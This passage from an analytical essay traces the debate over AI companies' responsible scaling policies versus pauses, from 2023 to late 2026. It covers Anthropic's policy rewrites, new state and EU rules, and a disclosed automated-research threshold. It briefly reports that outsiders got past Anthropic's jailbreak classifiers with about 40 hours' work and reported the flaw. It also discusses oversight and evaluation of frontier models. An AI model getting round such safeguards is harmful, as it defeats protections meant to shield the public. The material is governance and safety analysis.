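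Hubinger also disputed that RSPs and pauses were rivals, calling RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause, as opposed to a permanent stop, must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. He added that companies and governments find it easier to give up possible future gains than present ones, and so will accept strict limits on models that don't exist yet. By the same reasoning, though, they will resist those limits once such a model is nearly ready and the gains are close.

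A defender of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter pointed out that Hubinger's translation drops the letter's demand that companies stop first and resume only after showing that the risk had been dealt with. Under an RSP, a company continues until its own tests show danger, and if it pauses, it decides when to resume under the same competitive pressure that made it scale. The defender wanted outside organisations to make that decision. In a separate exchange, Hubinger conceded that Anthropic's existing security conditions were a relatively weak commitment to pause, because the company could always meet them with enough time and effort.

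Christiano's complaint that pause advocacy lacked a coherent policy was only partly fair. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) included a draft declaration and a plan for the months after the summit, and the institute's later Safety Standards Policy combined regulation with specific standards. PauseAI made a simpler demand and held international protests on 21 October. According to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), a poll by Control AI and YouGov found that 60% of the British public supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. A campaign group's poll doesn't show that governments could agree on an enforceable treaty, and Christiano was probably right that a global pause wasn't achievable that autumn. But that doesn't mean governments would have done less without RSPs, because they could have started with a stricter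 law that fell short of a pause.

### Does a weak rule use up the chance of a strong one?

Akash Wasil, who co-wrote *Taking control*, thought they might well have done so. In comments on Karnofsky's post, he argued that the British government wanted something substantial to show its voters, and might use up a brief period of political attention on a bland measure if companies offered one it could present as responsible. He also feared that regulators would inherit a bad default, under which companies keep scaling until someone proves a model highly dangerous. He thought companies should have to show that scaling is safe. A defender replied that good RSPs would require a company to make a safety argument before each risky step, but admitted that it was unclear whether voluntary policies, or the laws that followed, would demand good arguments.

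Hubinger thought worries like Wasil's rested on a "resource mindset", which treats political influence as a limited supply that has to be used wisely. He believed that small successes lead to larger ones, and cited research finding that US presidents' victories in Congress tend to increase their approval and make later victories easier. This is some evidence that influence grows with use, but weaker evidence on whether legislators return to a subject they think they have already dealt with. Hubinger also expected governments to act readily when, say, 80% of companies had committed to safety standards and the other 20% were going ahead recklessly.

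Control AI acted on the fear that Wasil described. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* said the policies would let companies scale "without limits or guardrails". That is wrong about Anthropic's policy, which required the company to stop scaling if it didn't meet certain security requirements. The group claimed credit for keeping scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué, and said the prime minister had refused to use the term when asked. This is the group's own account, and it doesn't establish what the summit would have agreed to without the campaign.

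Political scientists have tested whether voluntary action by companies weakens support for regulation in other industries. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked voters, activists and government officials how strongly they supported a strict environmental rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described what companies might do voluntarily, and asked again. The described programme involved either every company in the industry or only half of them, and was either substantial (containers with 70% recycled content) or modest (30%). Relatively modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry joined.

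Malhotra (2019) reported what this could mean for political outcomes, based on simulations:

| What the companies do | How often the side favouring regulation dominates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The whole industry makes a modest effort | 16% |
| The whole industry makes a substantial effort | 4% |

A modest effort by the whole industry had an effect of 52 percentage points, compared with 64 for a substantial one. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective, because people cared more about how many companies took part than about what they did. This is a problem for Christiano, who wanted every developer to adopt a policy at least as good as Anthropic's. If all developers adopted weak policies, the public might be nearly as satisfied as with strong ones. Hubinger's example of an 80/20 split avoids this problem only while some companies have not adopted a policy.

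Other research suggests that voluntary commitments can increase support for regulation. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) describes the findings as contradictory, and mentions a study in which commitments by individual firms moderately increased support. Two further studies, published together in 2019, measured support for laws requiring practices that companies had just adopted. Announcing the change could increase support, perhaps because it led people to see a problem that needed regulation, though the effect varied with people's politics.

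These results may conflict less than they seem to. Malhotra and his colleagues asked about a ban, which is much stricter than what the companies offered, while the 2019 pair asked about making the companies' own practice compulsory. If the pattern carries over to AI, RSPs would help pass a law that makes RSPs mandatory but reduce support for a pause. Christiano and the pause advocates could then both be right about the outcome each cared about most. But plastic packaging is a distant comparison, and none of these experiments presented a voluntary measure whose supporters said it was no substitute for law.

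Polls from 2026 show that company policies have not persuaded most people to leave AI to the companies. In a seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people choosing between ways of regulating AI generally preferred public governance to private self-regulation. AIPI, an advocacy institute, found in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that US voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Neither poll can show whether support for regulation would have been higher if no company had published an RSP.

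AIPI also asked about a choice closer to the one between standards and a pause. Support for banning local data centres was 57%, but fell by about a third, to 38%, when the pollsters offered standards as a milder alternative. A pause advocate would see that as a loss, but Christiano wanted compulsory standards and thought a full pause was unlikely anyway.

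## What became of the policies and of regulation, 2023 to 2026

Christiano had wanted other developers to adopt something at least as good as Anthropic's policy. Anthropic recalled in 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had one, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review published by the research organisation GovAI. It is less clear whether the others were as good as Anthropic's. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thought that other companies had taken up only a limited amount of the substance, in remarks the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

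### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protective measures in May 2025 as a precaution, because its staff could no longer make a good enough case that its models wouldn't help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company had no proof that the models were dangerous.

The best evidence that the policy caused this work comes from Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 with the RSP as his main job. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that without something very like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals). Researchers built classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, largely because the policy pressured them to. Other departments then had to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with customers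 whose harmless requests were blocked, and get the companies that resell Anthropic's models to use the classifiers too. Karnofsky thought a goal involving so many busy people would normally have failed, but he was unsure whether this one deserved all the effort it got.

It is also unclear how much the safeguards would hinder a determined attacker. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Habryka guessed that anyone could get past them with about ten hours' work. His example involved sarin, a chemical weapon that the safeguards didn't cover at the time. One of the people behind that example replied that they had later got past the biological filters too, with roughly 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic fixed the flaw once they reported it.

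Security went less smoothly. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the model weights. The company reasoned that the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of users with a jailbreak, and much less from theft. Karnofsky recalled that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and he thought protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Christiano had expected a developer with written requirements either to meet them or to fall clearly short and stop. Anthropic instead narrowed the requirement, perhaps for good reasons, so an outsider would not have seen a clear failure.

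Anthropic had already loosened other parts of version 1.0. In October 2024 it dropped preset tests and the sixfold safety buffer, and it doubled the maximum interval between tests to six months. The autonomy threshold became a "checkpoint" that triggered further study instead of ASL-3. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

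Version 2 also broadened the escape clause, which had covered only extreme emergencies. The clause now applied if any other frontier developer, even an ordinary commercial rival, passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent protective measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

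### What the new laws require

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is a transparency law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework but leaves most of its content to them. They must describe how they test for catastrophic risks, what protective measures they use and how they secure model weights. They must also follow their frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer chooses its own capability thresholds and can rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic addresses these duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a promise in its RSP doesn't automatically have legal force.

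New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature agreed to remove that ban. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed a bill with a comparable ban.

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to Christiano's idea. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves in advance. The Act also lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it if it doesn't comply. None of the three specifies a capability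 at which every developer must stop.

Anthropic claims that RSPs helped to inform all three, and Williams and Freund call the companies' frameworks a foundation for them, but neither cites a legislator or a drafting record. The stronger evidence is that SB 53 requires a document much like an RSP, and that companies had been publishing such documents for two years before it passed. Karnofsky also reported that, in his experience, policymakers cared enormously about whether a safety practice was feasible without slowing the industry, which made it much easier to require things companies already did. This fits what happened in New York, where negotiations removed the ban but kept the duty to publish a framework, which the leading companies had already taken on.

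This supports Christiano's claim that published policies make regulation easier, at least when the regulation resembles them. It also fits his critics' fear that governments would copy the RSPs and go no further. Karnofsky himself wrote that lawmakers had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious protective measures or a pause under particular circumstances.

### Version 3.0 drops the pause commitment

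Anthropic still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more of the model's uses. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding and would probably require security good enough to stop states from stealing the model's weights. The company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

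Anthropic also added two kinds of public document. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company is continuing. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that are ambitious but not "hard commitments". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 the company had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of its deadline. The system was meant to match all the outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding jailbreaks.

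Anthropic gave four main reasons for the rewrite:

- Test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high.
- If it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.
- Governments had moved slowly and come to care more about competitiveness. Karnofsky noted that RSPs appeared in 2023, when the prospects for aggressive regulation were roughly at their peak.
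- One company could not achieve the security that higher levels called for. RAND, a research institute, had written that its top security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky added a reason that bears on Christiano's argument. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down, possibly for years, if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models had not, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls. As Christiano had hoped, the prospect of a pause sped up work on protective measures at ASL-3, where the goal was achievable. At higher levels, Anthropic saw no realistic way to meet the requirement, and the prospect of a pause gave it a reason to doubt the evidence of danger.

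Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps this structure. The company still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

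Christiano had listed four things he hoped would improve in Anthropic's policy, and version 3.4 shows how each turned out.

| What Christiano wanted in 2023 | Anthropic's policy in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tests with a clearer relationship to risk | No preset tests for most dangers; Risk Reports set out the evidence and the company's reasoning |
| Audits that would give outsiders confidence in its security | A roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, which does not judge the results |
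| Independent oversight of changes to the policy | The board still approves changes, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| A clearer ASL-4 | No ASL-4; developers should instead make a "strong argument" that their models are safe |

Greenblatt had called the missing ASL-4 measures an IOU. Anthropic abandoned fixed levels for future models without ever clearly defining those measures. But outside scrutiny increased. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval.

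Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but warmed to it. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also argued that if only regulation can solve the problem of reckless rivals, Anthropic should have lobbied for it much harder.

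### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Habryka thought so. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He cited a 2023 exchange in which a critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, and Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy.

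Hubinger answered in 2026 that he had described what the policy required and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change it. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then amends its privacy policy and shares them. Hubinger is right about the wording, since the text had always allowed amendments, but the critic had asked what would actually make Anthropic pause, and an honest answer would have included that the company might rewrite the policy. Thomas conceded that many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and said that this showed poor judgement.

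Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He did not want the company to pause merely because it had once said it would, but he thought people should still hold it to account. His larger complaint was that people worried about AI could have campaigned in 2023 for immediate limits on computing power, but put most of their effort into conditional commitments and the tests to trigger them. He now considered that a huge waste. "There are no ifs, there are also no thens", he wrote. That is a fair description of the higher levels, but it overstates the case for ASL-3, where Anthropic judged that it might have met the condition and then put the measures in place. Another commenter, who had once disagreed with Habryka about RSPs, said that Habryka's perspective had "aged better than mine", but rejected significant parts of his conclusions.

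Hubinger conceded more about the strategy than about the promise. He said his case for RSPs had always depended heavily on governments turning them into regulation. He now thought this extremely unlikely and advised people to put less weight on the idea.

Karnofsky defended the change without regret. He said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs, which were meant to speed up work on protective measures, try out practices that regulators might adopt and build agreement about the risks. But he thought that he and METR had made a mistake in 2023 by imagining a single threshold that a company would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for its warnings to persuade governments. By 2026 he expected a long period in which companies could not show whether their models were safe or dangerous. He thought a company that paused during that period would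 seem to be raising a false alarm.

This is a serious problem for Christiano's argument, which relied on evidence of danger to create the political will that was missing in 2023. One commenter replied to Karnofsky that political will depends partly on what people do, and that Anthropic's chief executive had helped suppress it by publicly dismissing a pause.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, said that people had used Anthropic's commitments to argue for voluntary policies at a time when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation. Christiano's case most needed to rule out the possibility that voluntary policies would make regulation less likely in this way. Thomas asked how the commitments had done so. He thought the voluntary trial had been useful because precise thresholds set years in advance had worked badly, and no country was now stuck with a law based on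 them.

### Crossing a threshold in November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in documents for its stock market listing, that it had met the new policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have otherwise. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled pace. Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

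METR, which now reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports, had concluded five days earlier that the company might already have crossed the line by July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated that the unredacted report's figures implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the line by then. Outsiders cannot easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as it might help rival developers.

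A dramatic acceleration of AI progress was also one of the higher thresholds in the old policy. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if a model crossed it. Under version 3.4, the company instead plans to research stronger security, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, test its models' behaviour more thoroughly and publish the results for outside review. Anthropic has revised its definition of the threshold twice since February.

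Meanwhile Anthropic had begun to ask for stronger laws. In June 2026 it called for governments to have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In November its chief executive, Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed laws that would require audits, put independent evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

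That month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the company's decision to drop the pause commitment. The centre reported in its newsletter *AISN #86* that they had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

By early December, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in force. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one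 Republican backer, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, similar to a rule Christiano suggested in 2023. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.
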